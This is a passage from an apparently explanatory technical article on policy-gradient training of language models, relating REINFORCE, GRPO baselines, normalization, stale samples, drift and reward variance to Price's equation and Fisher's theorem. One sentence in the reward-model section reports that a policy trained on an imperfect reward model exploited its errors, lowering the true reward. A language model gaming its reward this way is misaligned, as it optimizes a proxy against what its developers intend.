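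Direct comparisons on tasks with checkable answers have given mixed results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Dividing by the standard deviation lowered the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 0.85 to 0.60, but made little difference for a model with 3 billion parameters, which reached 0.84 without the division and 0.86 with it. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, compared dividing within each group, dividing within a larger batch and not normalizing. It found no significant difference in performance or in how answer length grew.

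One compromise is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Every prompt then has the same divisor, which removes the difficulty bias while keeping the update independent of the overall scale of rewards. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that dividing by a batch-wide constant leaves the best policy for its training step unchanged, whereas a divisor that varies between prompts breaks its guarantee of convergence. A batch-wide divisor should also avoid most of the overconfidence in forecasting, since it barely depends on how any one event turned out.

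In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested these choices on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using mathematics problems of varying difficulty and 8 answers per prompt. Removing the standard deviation made training more stable and effective on easy problems, where nearly all the answers in most groups received the same reward, making the groups' standard deviations tiny. Overall, they recommend subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation.

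*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) found that normalizing over the batch made training on document search almost useless, because differences in difficulty between queries outweighed differences between answers to the same query. This is consistent with the extra noise that a batch-wide baseline adds, but it is only weak evidence against a batch-wide divisor. Subtracting only the group mean worked best in that setting, although the advantages still needed rescaling afterwards.

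A batch-wide divisor may also matter less than it seems because Adam, the optimizer that most developers use for language models, already divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Multiplying all rewards by a constant therefore has little effect on training. Adam cannot cancel a divisor that differs between prompts, because it rescales only the prompts' combined gradient.

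## What moves the policy besides the covariance?

The expected update equals the covariance only when the actions come from the policy in training. For actions from any other source, the definition of covariance gives

E[R s] = Cov(R, s) + E[R] E[s]

where s is the current policy's score and the averages run over the actions that training actually receives. The last term, mean reward times mean score, can move the policy even when every action earns the same reward.

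Suppose the three-action policy has probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but a different policy, the sampler, chooses the actions with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). For a softmax, the mean score is the sampler's probabilities minus the policy's, or (0.1, 0, −0.1). A constant reward of 1 has zero covariance with the score, but it still pushes the logits by (0.1, 0, −0.1), which moves the policy towards the sampler.

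| Rewards for A, B, C | Covariance | Mean reward × mean score | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.10, 0, −0.10) | (0.10, 0, −0.10) |
| 1, 2, 4 | (−0.36, 0.12, 0.24) | (0.16, 0, −0.16) | (−0.20, 0.12, 0.08) |
| 11, 12, 14 | (−0.36, 0.12, 0.24) | (1.16, 0, −1.16) | (0.80, 0.12, −0.92) |

In the last row, the extra 10 points reverse the update, so it favours the worst action because the sampler chooses it most often. With large positive rewards and no baseline, REINFORCE mostly learns to imitate the sampler.

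Subtracting a baseline b changes the last term to (E[R] − b) E[s]. On-policy, where the policy supplies its own samples, the baseline affects only the noise, but here it also changes the expected update. The expected update equals the covariance only when b is the sampler's mean reward, which is 1.6 for the rewards 1, 2 and 4. Even then, the covariance is not the gradient of the policy's mean reward, which is (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42), because the sampler picks C too rarely. Recovering the gradient requires importance weights, the ratios of the policy's probabilities to the sampler's.

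### Covariance rules for synapses

The score has mean zero by construction when the policy supplies its own samples. Neural activity doesn't, so a synapse that learns from the product of reward and activity has to subtract a mean somewhere. In the model that Loewenstein studied, the synapse may subtract the mean reward, the mean activity or both. Let e₁ be the share of the mean reward that it fails to subtract, and e₂ the share of the mean activity. With N for the activity and η for the learning rate, the average change in the synapse's strength is

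η (Cov(R, N) + e₁ e₂ E[R] E[N])

Removing either mean completely is enough. If the synapse removes 90% of both, the leftover is 1% of the product of the means.

Loewenstein simulated a synapse that subtracted the mean activity exactly (e₂ = 0) but did not subtract the mean reward (e₁ = 1). Its strength stayed roughly constant for 300 trials. When he then reduced the subtraction by 10%, the strength rose steadily until he added a decay term at trial 600.

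The simulated animal's choices hardly changed, though. They stayed close to the matching law, the observation that animals divide their choices between two options in proportion to the rewards received from each. Choices in the model depend on the ratio of two synaptic strengths, so growth common to both has little effect, just as adding the same number to every logit leaves a softmax policy unchanged. The error did make choices slightly more even than the rewards, which is also common in real animals. An exact covariance rule can also compensate for a bias in the circuit that makes the choice, but the faulty rule does so only partly.

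The baseline also has to suit the task. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) reviews rules in which a reward signal such as dopamine multiplies a record of recent activity at the synapse. A running average of past rewards works as the baseline for a single task. But if an animal alternates between a task with a mean reward of 1 and another with a mean reward of 3, the running average is about 2. Synapses active in the higher-reward task then strengthen regardless of what the animal does, and those active in the lower-reward task weaken, so the animal learns neither task.

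A modeller can use the leftover term, the product of the means, deliberately. Frémaux and Gerstner describe a model by Izhikevich in which rewards are positive and the activity term is slightly negative on average. The product of the means is therefore negative, so it weakens every synapse a little, while the covariance strengthens the one synapse whose activity earns the reward.

Some evidence suggests that real brains subtract expected reward. Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (*Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, 2023) let fruit flies choose repeatedly between two odours and rewarded them by using light to activate their sugar-sensing neurons. The flies' choices roughly followed the matching law, and on average a covariance rule fitted them better than a rule without subtraction.

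The researchers then activated the dopamine neurons directly, which bypasses any earlier stage that could subtract an expectation. In their model, rewards can then only weaken synapses, so the synapses for both odours end up weak. The model predicted a preference of about 75% when only one odour earned rewards, and no preference when the odours had reward probabilities of 80% and 20%. The flies' behaviour roughly matched these predictions, whereas flies rewarded through the sugar neurons learned in both cases. The groups contained only six to eight flies, and direct stimulation may also differ from a natural reward in strength. But the flies failed to learn only in the case the model predicted, which is better evidence than a general loss of learning would be.

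### Stale samples in language models

Language models often train on answers from an older version of themselves. Running code or waiting for a human rating can take minutes or hours, and developers don't want processors to sit idle in the meantime. They may also use each answer for several updates because generating answers takes a lot of computation. Even fresh answers are subject to the mismatch between programs that Han and Hu describe, and *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) calls some mismatch inevitable in practical systems.

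Subtracting each prompt's group mean from its rewards removes the leftover term, because the advantages then sum to zero and the update becomes a sample covariance, whatever the source of the answers. Subtracting the mean of the whole batch instead leaves the difference between the prompt's mean reward and the batch's, multiplied by the mean score. This term only adds noise when training is on-policy. With a mismatched sampler, it adds a bias that pushes the policy towards the sampler on easy prompts and away from it on hard ones, as in the example of the animal that alternates between two tasks.

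Removing the leftover term can still make training less stable. In the ordinary REINFORCE update for a softmax, the logit of action c changes in proportion to π(c) (r(c) − E[R]), which shrinks as the policy concentrates on one action. With samples from a fixed sampler μ and its mean reward E_μ[R] as the baseline, the update is proportional to μ(c) (r(c) − E_μ[R]), which doesn't depend on the current policy. The logits therefore keep changing at a constant rate for as long as training reuses the samples, and the probability of the action with the largest update approaches 1.

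Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where such training ends for any baseline. If the baseline b is below every reward, the policy converges to

π(c) = μ(c) (r(c) − b) / (E[R] − b)

which is the result of one generation of selection on the sampler, with r(c) − b as fitness. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, likewise describe reusing samples as a series of stages, each of which moves the policy towards a reward-weighted copy of the sampler. Adding a constant to every reward therefore changes the final policy here, just as it changes relative fitness in Price's equation.

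With rewards of 1, 2 and 4 and a sampler that chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the limits are:

| Baseline | Final probabilities of A, B, C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42, 0.55, 0.03 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0, 0.93, 0.07 | 2.14 |
| 1.42, the sampler's mean reward | 0, 1, 0 | 2.00 |

With the mean as the baseline, the probability of C falls toward zero even though C is the best action, because the sampler rarely picks it. With a baseline of 1, C keeps a nonzero probability, which rises to 0.19, 0.41 and 0.68 over the next three rounds if each round trains on new samples from the latest policy.

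Arnal and colleagues proved that a baseline below the sampler's mean reward never lowers the mean reward from one round to the next. But the baseline must also be low enough for the policy to keep the best action. In the example that means below about 1.1, and with a baseline of 1.3 the policy would lose C in the first round. A very low baseline avoids both problems, but the policy improves slowly.

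They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, with rewards of 1 and −1, groups of 8 answers, and a sampler replaced only every 250 steps. All seven runs that used the group mean as the baseline eventually collapsed, losing accuracy on both training and test problems. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable, while raising it above the mean made the collapse happen sooner. A delay of 250 steps is long, so the experiment tests the theory in severe conditions and doesn't show that the group mean is dangerous in ordinary training.

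The likely cause is how training treats wrong answers. On-policy, a wrong answer that becomes unlikely stops appearing in the samples, so training stops pushing it down. With a fixed set of samples, training keeps pushing it down, and its log-probability can fall without limit. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a related failure. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but each multiplies a log-probability, so the upward and downward parts of the loss stop balancing if the current log-probabilities of good and bad answers come to differ in scale.

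Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times the mean score to the update. The mean score under the sampler is the gradient of the average log-probability that the policy assigns to the sampler's answers, so the added term is supervised training to imitate those answers, with weight δ. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets the lowered baseline in the same way. This term made REINFORCE copy a bad sampler at the start of this section, but it is useful when its weight is small, because it keeps the policy close to answers whose rewards are known.

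### Other ways to handle stale samples

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, proved that a positive baseline pushes the policy away from the sampler and a negative one pulls it closer. But a baseline low enough to guarantee stability gives no wrong answer a negative weight, so the model learns little from its mistakes. To avoid relying on the baseline for stability, they designed TOPR, which gives correct answers their full weight but multiplies the weight of each wrong answer by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the sampler, capped at 1. The push on a wrong answer then fades as the answer becomes unlikely.

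In a test on primary-school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B improved at first under plain REINFORCE and then collapsed. By the end, most of its outputs didn't state an answer in the required form. With TOPR, the model kept improving. It also did better than when trained on correct answers alone, so including the wrong answers helped.

Le Roux and colleagues also varied the baseline under TOPR, and accuracy was highest when correct answers made up only about 10–20% of the total weight. For a dataset in which half the answers are correct and the rewards are 1 and −1, this corresponds to a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8, far above the mean reward of 0. Arnal and colleagues advise lowering the baseline instead, but they do so to limit the damage from wrong answers, which TOPR limits by other means. The two findings are therefore compatible, but no single rule for the baseline suits every off-policy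 method.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, studied when updates computed from another policy's samples leave the best policy unchanged. They proved that, apart from special cases, this requires either importance weights for whole answers or a penalty for deviating from a reference policy, combined with the right baseline. Importance weights for whole answers are very noisy because each is a product of one ratio per token.

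The penalty works because the best policy gives every action the same penalized value, r − β log(π/π_ref), and a constant has zero covariance with the score under any sampler. In the three-action example, with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the reference and a penalty strength of 1.9, the best policy is (0.253, 0.257, 0.490), which gives all three actions a penalized value of about 2.29. If training subtracts the sampler's mean penalized value, the average update at this policy is zero, whichever policy samples the actions.

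Cao and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to lower the baseline slightly below that mean. With the lower baseline, they guarantee that the trained policy is nearly as good as any policy the samples cover well, whereas their guarantee without it requires samples that cover every policy the model could represent.

Evidence from outside these groups is mixed. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared a lowered baseline with GRPO on stale samples. With the lowered baseline, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 46.4 to 48.4 and the MATH500 score rose from 70.2 to 79.2, but the scores on AMC23 and AIME25, two sets of competition problems, fell by more than 4 points each.

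### Chance in finite samples

Even with the right sampler and a covariance of exactly zero, the policy can still move. Suppose a coin toss decides every reward, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the three-action policy draws A, A, B and C and earns 1, 0, 0 and 1. The two draws of A cancel, and the leave-one-out estimate from this group is (0, −0.17, 0.17), so the update favours C over B by chance.

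These errors have mean zero, but they accumulate as a random walk. With a step size of 0.1, a baseline of 0.5 and one sample per step, the logits after 100 steps are typically about 0.4 from where they began. A constant covariance moves the logits in proportion to the number of steps, while the random walk's typical distance grows with the square root of that number, so noise matters most when the covariance is small.

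Biologists call the corresponding process random genetic drift. In a small population, some types leave more offspring by luck, so their shares change even when all types have equal prospects. Price's equation includes this drift in its selection term, because it defines fitness as the actual number of offspring. If four plants had equal prospects and the tallest happened to leave the most offspring, the covariance between height and fitness for that generation would be positive. The sample covariance in REINFORCE also combines a real association with luck, and only the average over many samples separates them.

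### Selection, mutation and drift in a two-armed bandit

Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, extended the comparison by matching policy-gradient training to Kimura's equation, a standard model of how two competing types change in frequency. They considered a two-action bandit, a task with one situation and two fixed actions. Let x be the probability of action 1, r₁ and r₂ the actions' mean rewards, σ₁² and σ₂² their reward variances, and b the baseline.

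Fabbricatore and Palyulin derived their equations for the natural gradient by expanding the change in x for small step sizes α. Repeating the calculation with the ordinary gradient gives the table's REINFORCE column. The first two rows give the average change per step, and the third gives half the variance of the change.

| Their label | Natural gradient | REINFORCE | Kimura's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
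| Selection | α x(1 − x)(r₁ − r₂) | α x²(1 − x)²(r₁ − r₂) | x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂) |
| Mutation | (α²/2)(1 − 2x) m | (α²/2) x²(1 − x)²(1 − 2x) m | μ₂₁(1 − x) − μ₁₂x |
| Random genetic drift | (α²/2) x(1 − x) d, plus a term in α⁴ | (α²/2) x³(1 − x)³ d | x(1 − x)/(2N) |

In Kimura's equation, f₁ and f₂ are the fitnesses of the two types, μ₁₂ is the rate at which type 1 mutates into type 2, μ₂₁ is the reverse rate, and N is the population size. The other two symbols are

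m = (1 − x)(σ₁² + (r₁ − b)²) + x(σ₂² + (r₂ − b)²)

d = (1 − x)σ₁² + xσ₂² + [(1 − x)(r₁ − b) + x(r₂ − b)]²

The label "selection" is right for the natural gradient. The product x(1 − x)(r₁ − r₂) is the covariance between the reward and a variable that equals 1 when the policy chooses action 1, and it has exactly Kimura's form. REINFORCE has an extra factor of x(1 − x), which makes it slow when an action is rare.

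"Random genetic drift" is a reasonable name for the noise. Setting the two expressions equal gives an effective population size of N = 1/(α²d). N is between 5,000 and 10,000, depending on x, for a step size of 0.01, mean rewards of 1 and −1, reward variances of 1 and no baseline. Halving the step size halves selection but quarters the variance of the noise, so selection becomes stronger relative to drift, as it does in a larger population.

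But a developer can shrink this drift with a baseline. If each action's reward is fixed, the least-variance baseline for two actions, (1 − x)r₁ + xr₂, makes d zero, even though the policy still samples only one action per step. No baseline can remove genetic drift, which comes from the limited number of offspring.

The α⁴ term has no counterpart in Kimura's equation and is unreliable. Fabbricatore and Palyulin drop a term in α³ because they say it is almost always zero, but its factor x(1 − x)(1 − 2x) is zero only at x = 0, 0.5 and 1. The α⁴ term also grows without limit as x approaches 0 or 1.

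"Mutation" is the least apt of the three labels, because no action turns into another. The term pushes x towards one half, as equal mutation rates would, but it does so because of the shape of the softmax. At x = 0.9, raising the difference between the two logits by 0.5 takes x to 0.937, while lowering it by 0.5 takes x to 0.845, so equally likely steps up and down reduce x on average.

The difference is greatest for rare actions. Mutation can bring back a type that has disappeared, but the natural gradient can't bring back action 1 once its probability x reaches zero. The policy draws action 1 with probability x, and a single draw can raise x by at most 1, so the average gain from such draws is at most x. Draws of the other action also change x only in proportion to x. The natural-gradient formula wrongly implies that the action can return, because its second term stays positive at x = 0.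 The formula fails here because it assumes small steps, whereas a natural-gradient step after a rare action is proportional to 1/x.

Fabbricatore and Palyulin conclude that a large step size pushes the policy away from certainty, but this does not hold in general. Mei and colleagues show that with positive rewards and no baseline, the natural gradient can settle permanently on the wrong action. For REINFORCE, the so-called mutation term vanishes as an action's probability approaches 0 or 1, so it does not steadily reintroduce an action that the policy has almost stopped trying.

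### Random rewards that raised test scores

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that language models could improve at mathematics when their rewards were random. According to a later review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

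If the reward doesn't depend on the answer, its covariance with the score is zero, and subtracting the group mean removes the mean-times-mean term. Only chance remains, which could move the model but wouldn't tend to improve it, so a large gain needs another explanation.

One explanation is clipping. GRPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when it was sampled, and compares this ratio with an upper limit, often 1.2. Above the limit, a positive advantage has no effect, but a negative advantage still lowers the token's probability. Random rewards produce both signs equally often, so a token above the limit loses probability on average. A token that started at a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, but one that started at 0.9 can't reach it, because its probability would have to be 1.08. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, which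 strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

This is consistent with the covariance identity because clipping changes the number that multiplies a token's score. That number is no longer the random advantage, and it can covary with the score even though the reward does not. When the sampler and the policy match exactly, every ratio starts at 1, so the bias appears only after training takes a step and then reuses the same samples.

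*Spurious Rewards* argued that clipping amplified Qwen's existing tendency to reason in the style of code, which helps it with mathematics. That would explain why other models gained little. However, *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found the clipping bias too small to carry a learning signal. That work reported gains on models outside the Qwen family and attributed them to the strength of the model.

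Another explanation for the gains from random rewards is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. These gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and on an uncontaminated benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes another objection, that the gains came from details of the algorithm and the evaluation. In the experiments behind that objection, random rewards didn't improve reasoning consistently and sometimes made it worse.

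Contamination is the best-supported reason for the size of the gain on MATH-500, but it can't be the whole explanation. A model that has memorized the answers is easy to improve on that benchmark, but something still has to push it towards them, and a random reward alone does not. Clipping could provide that push, even a weak one, because such a model may need only a small change to start producing the answers. Training with random rewards, an exactly matched sampler and no clipping would test this, since any consistent improvement would then need a different cause.

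## How does variation limit the speed of learning?

The expected update can never be larger than the variation in reward and score allows. For each component of the score,

|Cov(R, s)| ≤ σ_R × σ_s

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the reward and σ_s that of the component. To derive this, subtract some multiple t of the score from the reward. The variance of what remains cannot be negative:

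σ_R² − 2t Cov(R, s) + t² σ_s² ≥ 0

Setting t = Cov(R, s)/σ_s² gives σ_R² ≥ Cov(R, s)²/σ_s², which is the bound.

In the three-action example, the limits for A, B and C are 0.57, 0.52 and 0.45, and the actual components have sizes 0.45, 0.03 and 0.42. B's component is far below its limit because B's reward is close to the mean.

The limit reaches zero in two cases. If every action the policy takes earns the same reward, σ_R is zero, even if that reward is terrible. If the policy always takes the same action, σ_s is zero. A policy that hardly varies also earns nearly the same reward each time, unless the environment adds randomness, so the two cases tend to occur together. Suppose the three-action policy chose A, the worst action, with probability 0.98, and B and C with probability 0.01 each. It would have more to learn than before, but the update for A's logit would shrink from −0.45 to −0.04.

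### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Evolution has a similar limit. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher stated that mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. A simple version follows from Price's equation when the trait is fitness itself. If W is a parent's number of offspring and w = W/E[W] its relative fitness, the selection term is

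Cov(w, W) = Var(W) / E[W]

For the four plants, the number of offspring has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.5, so selection adds 1.5/2 = 0.75 to the mean. If every offspring is as fertile as its parent, the next generation averages 2.75 offspring per plant.

Fisher's own version counts only genetic variance, since offspring don't inherit a parent's good luck. Many biologists took the theorem to mean that mean fitness always rises, until Price showed in 1972 that it describes only the part of the change due to selection and leaves out every other cause, such as a worsening climate.

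Ghosh and colleagues proved the counterpart for policies. Reweighting by return, the improvement half of their two operations, turns a mean return of E[R] into E[R²]/E[R], which equals

E[R] × (1 + Var(R) / E[R]²)

In the three-action example, the mean reward after one step of selection is 1.9 × (1 + 1.29/3.61) = 2.58. In a deterministic environment, a nearly deterministic policy has almost no variance in return, so reweighting hardly changes the policy. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that such policies are dangerous because they stall learning, however well they perform.

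### Natural and ordinary gradients

For very small steps, we can compare how fast the mean reward rises per unit of step size. Under the natural gradient, each action's probability grows at a rate equal to its advantage, so the mean reward rises at a rate equal to the reward variance. Under the ordinary gradient, it rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the covariance vector. For a softmax with one logit per action, the two rates are

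- Natural gradient: Σ π(a) (r(a) − E[R])² = 1.29
- Ordinary gradient: Σ π(a)² (r(a) − E[R])² = 0.38

The natural gradient therefore matches Fisher's theorem, with reward as fitness. The ordinary gradient has an extra factor of π(a), which reduces the contribution of rare actions. Action C accounts for 68% of the first sum but only 46% of the second.

If a policy cannot change every probability freely, only part of the variance in reward contributes to the rate of learning. For example, if B and C share a parameter, the natural gradient's rate falls from 1.29 to 0.81. The missing 0.48 is the variance in reward between B and C, whose relative probabilities the policy cannot change. The remaining 0.81 is the variance that a linear regression of reward on the score explains, just as Fisher's genetic variance is the part of the variance in fitness that a linear regression on genes explains.

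### Why good but rare actions spread slowly

The ordinary gradient changes the logit of an action with probability x by only x(r − E[R]) per unit of step size. For a rare action, the softmax slows learning further, because a given change in the logit hardly changes the action's probability.

Consider a example with two actions, a good one that earns 1 and a bad one that earns 0, where a single logit sets the probability x of the good one. Under the natural gradient, x grows at a rate of x(1 − x), and under the ordinary gradient, at x²(1 − x)². Supervised training raises the log-probability of the good action directly. It changes the logit at a rate of 1 − x, which is close to 1 when x is small, so it avoids the ordinary gradient's slow start. The table gives the time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size) each method takes to raise x to one half, with exact gradients and tiny steps.

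| Starting probability | Natural gradient | Supervised training | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 10,017 |

Making the good action ten times rarer adds about 2.3 to each of the first two times but multiplies the last by nearly ten. Sampling noise causes none of this delay. With real samples, learning would also be delayed until the policy sampled the action.

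### Vanishing gradients in language models

For a language model, the rare action may be a kind of answer that it almost never writes. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes as the standard deviation of its reward does, however low the mean reward is. For rewards between −1 and 1, their bound is

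|∇J| ≤ 6 L γ σ_R^(2/3)

where L is the length of the answer in tokens and γ measures how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. The covariance form gives a tighter bound. One token's score has a length of at most √2 γ, so an answer's score has a length of at most √2 L γ, and therefore |∇J| ≤ √2 L γ σ_R. At σ_R = 0.01, this is about a twentieth of the published bound.

The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are small by current standards, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had almost no variation in reward before training, even though their mean reward was low. The model often continued the prompt's text instead of doing the task, so its answers all received similarly low rewards. Reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on these prompts. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's reward standard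 deviation before training and the size of the change in its mean reward during training was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training.

Poor sampling could also explain this, since a model that never produces a good answer cannot learn from one. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough answers to compute the exact gradient. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels for each example. Then, for some examples, they rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. For a simplified linear model, they also proved that reinforcement learning takes time at least of order 1/σ_R², while supervised training takes at most order log(1/σ_R). The table above shows the same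 pattern, because σ_R² is roughly x when x is small.

Raising the learning rate didn't help. It scales every prompt's gradient equally, so prompts with little variation still contribute almost nothing. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.10, and none of nine variants with higher learning rates, more random sampling or a bonus for randomness did better. Supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. Supervised training with only 40% of the steps and 1% of the labelled examples still gave 96% of the reward reached with the full version.

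### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

When human preferences supply the reward, developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They judge it mainly by accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but the covariance also depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow.

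They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, using an existing high-quality reward model as the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and built a sixth that ranked every pair of answers as the true reward did but gave the answers more similar scores. They then put all the rewards on a common scale and trained the language model with RLOO.

The sixth model had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.111, and it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models with variances of up to 0.630. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with an imperfect reward model worked better than training with the true reward, whose variance was 0.256. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect models and could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

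| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in the reward used for training | Correlation with gain in the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

These correlations come from a few reward models, including one designed to be accurate but make learning slow, so the negative values for accuracy are not a general rule. Variance predicts how fast the policy raises whatever reward it trains on, and accuracy affects whether the true reward rises too. Low variance may also slow learning less under GRPO, because dividing by each group's standard deviation cancels any uniform shrinking of the reward differences between answers to a prompt.

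### Groups whose answers all earn the same

Training sees only a sample of answers, so the variation can be zero in a group even when it isn't zero under the policy. With pass-or-fail rewards, a group of G answers is uniform, all right or all wrong, with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

where p is the policy's success rate on the prompt. Bay and Yearick calculated from Llama-3.1-8B's success rates that 44% of groups on Big-Math would be uniform with 8 answers each, and 17% with 64. About 11% of the problems had no successes or no failures in all 64 recorded attempts, so larger groups would help little there. The share of uniform groups also tends to rise during training, as the model masters more prompts.

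When every sample in a group gets the same reward, the reward contributes nothing to the update, but other terms in the training objective still do. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 problems that it had always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the penalty for leaving the reference policy dominated the updates. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by reward variance and measured the gradients from the reward and the penalties separately. The reward gradient grew with the variance, while the penalty gradient stayed about the same, so the penalties dominated where the variance was low.

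### What do filtering and resampling gain?

*DAPO* (2025), a report on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups and draws more prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. Adding this step to a system with several other improvements raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

If the replacements come from newly drawn prompts, dynamic sampling enlarges the expected update without changing its direction. When 44% of groups are uniform, the update becomes about 1.8 times as large. Refilling the batch also reduces the noise, because more groups contribute. Resampling answers to the same prompt until their rewards differ would change the balance between prompts, and it can take a lot of compute.

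*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how much such redrawing costs. If the program keeps sampling answers to one prompt until it has at least one right and one wrong, it needs on average

1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

answers. That is 3 at a success rate of 0.5, about 10 at 0.1 and 100 at 0.01. The same paper warns that published training curves often count only the learning steps, which can hide about five times as many sampling steps. *DAPO* reports that total training time hardly changed, because the longest answers dominate generation time and the model needed fewer steps. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, resampling raised success on the hardest prompts fastest but required 3.5 times as much sampling.

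Dropping uniform groups without replacing them takes less computation. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's estimated final reward on mathematics, as did permanently removing prompts once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. The gain from dropping groups is a little surprising, because doing so only enlarges a batch's reward-driven update. In later tests that undid the choices in the complete method one at a time, most versions ended at a similar reward. Setting the advantages of uniform groups to zero, rather than dropping the groups, does nothing because those advantages are already zero. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) confirmed this in a small test that found no consistent effect.

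Dynamic sampling has not helped in every test. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that training did better without dynamic sampling. The paper suggests that dynamic sampling can remove the correct answers and leave only inferior ones to compare. That explanation doesn't fit the method in *DAPO*, which discards whole groups and keeps only those with both right and wrong answers.

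Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, raise a different objection, that dynamic sampling strengthens the penalties on wrong answers more than the credit for rare right ones. At a success rate of 0.1 with groups of 8, the average penalty on a wrong answer is 1.92 times as large in mixed groups as in all groups, while the average credit for a right answer is almost the same. But the average penalty rises only because dynamic sampling drops all-wrong groups, where every advantage was zero. It doesn't change the balance between penalties and credit within each mixed group. Their remedy doubles the advantages of right answers in groups where fewer than half are right, and it raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by about 5 points over the best existing method tested. That supports giving rare successes more weight, but it isn't evidence that dynamic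 sampling had distorted the update.

Other methods keep hard prompts and try to get mixed groups from them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) samples more answers for harder prompts. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples answers in stages until one is right. If none is, it inserts a right answer that the model produced earlier.

However, more mixed groups may not be enough to speed up learning. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), prompts that improved slowly contributed to training in an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. But 22% of the slow prompts contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt. Reward variance sets only an upper limit on the update, and these prompts may have had little covariance between reward and any score component that would improve their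 answers.

Wang and colleagues filtered out more than uniform groups, training only on the prompts with the highest reward variance. With PPO, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's peak success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9% to 28.9%. It made no difference on Countdown, where the model already succeeded 97.9% of the time. With GRPO, success rose by 9 percentage points on Sokoban but fell by 3 on FrozenLake, a navigation game with slippery ice. When the researchers made the ice more random, the benefit of filtering disappeared once chance affected at least 80% of moves. Much of the variance in reward then came from luck, which doesn't covary with the score.

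Grading errors have the same effect. In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, flipping about 15% of the grader's verdicts raised the share of mixed groups from 22% to 69%. When the policy never solves a prompt, such errors give the reward a variance of about 0.13 but no covariance with the score, so a filter based on variance keeps groups that the policy can't learn from.

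## Can the covariance predict how other properties of the policy change?

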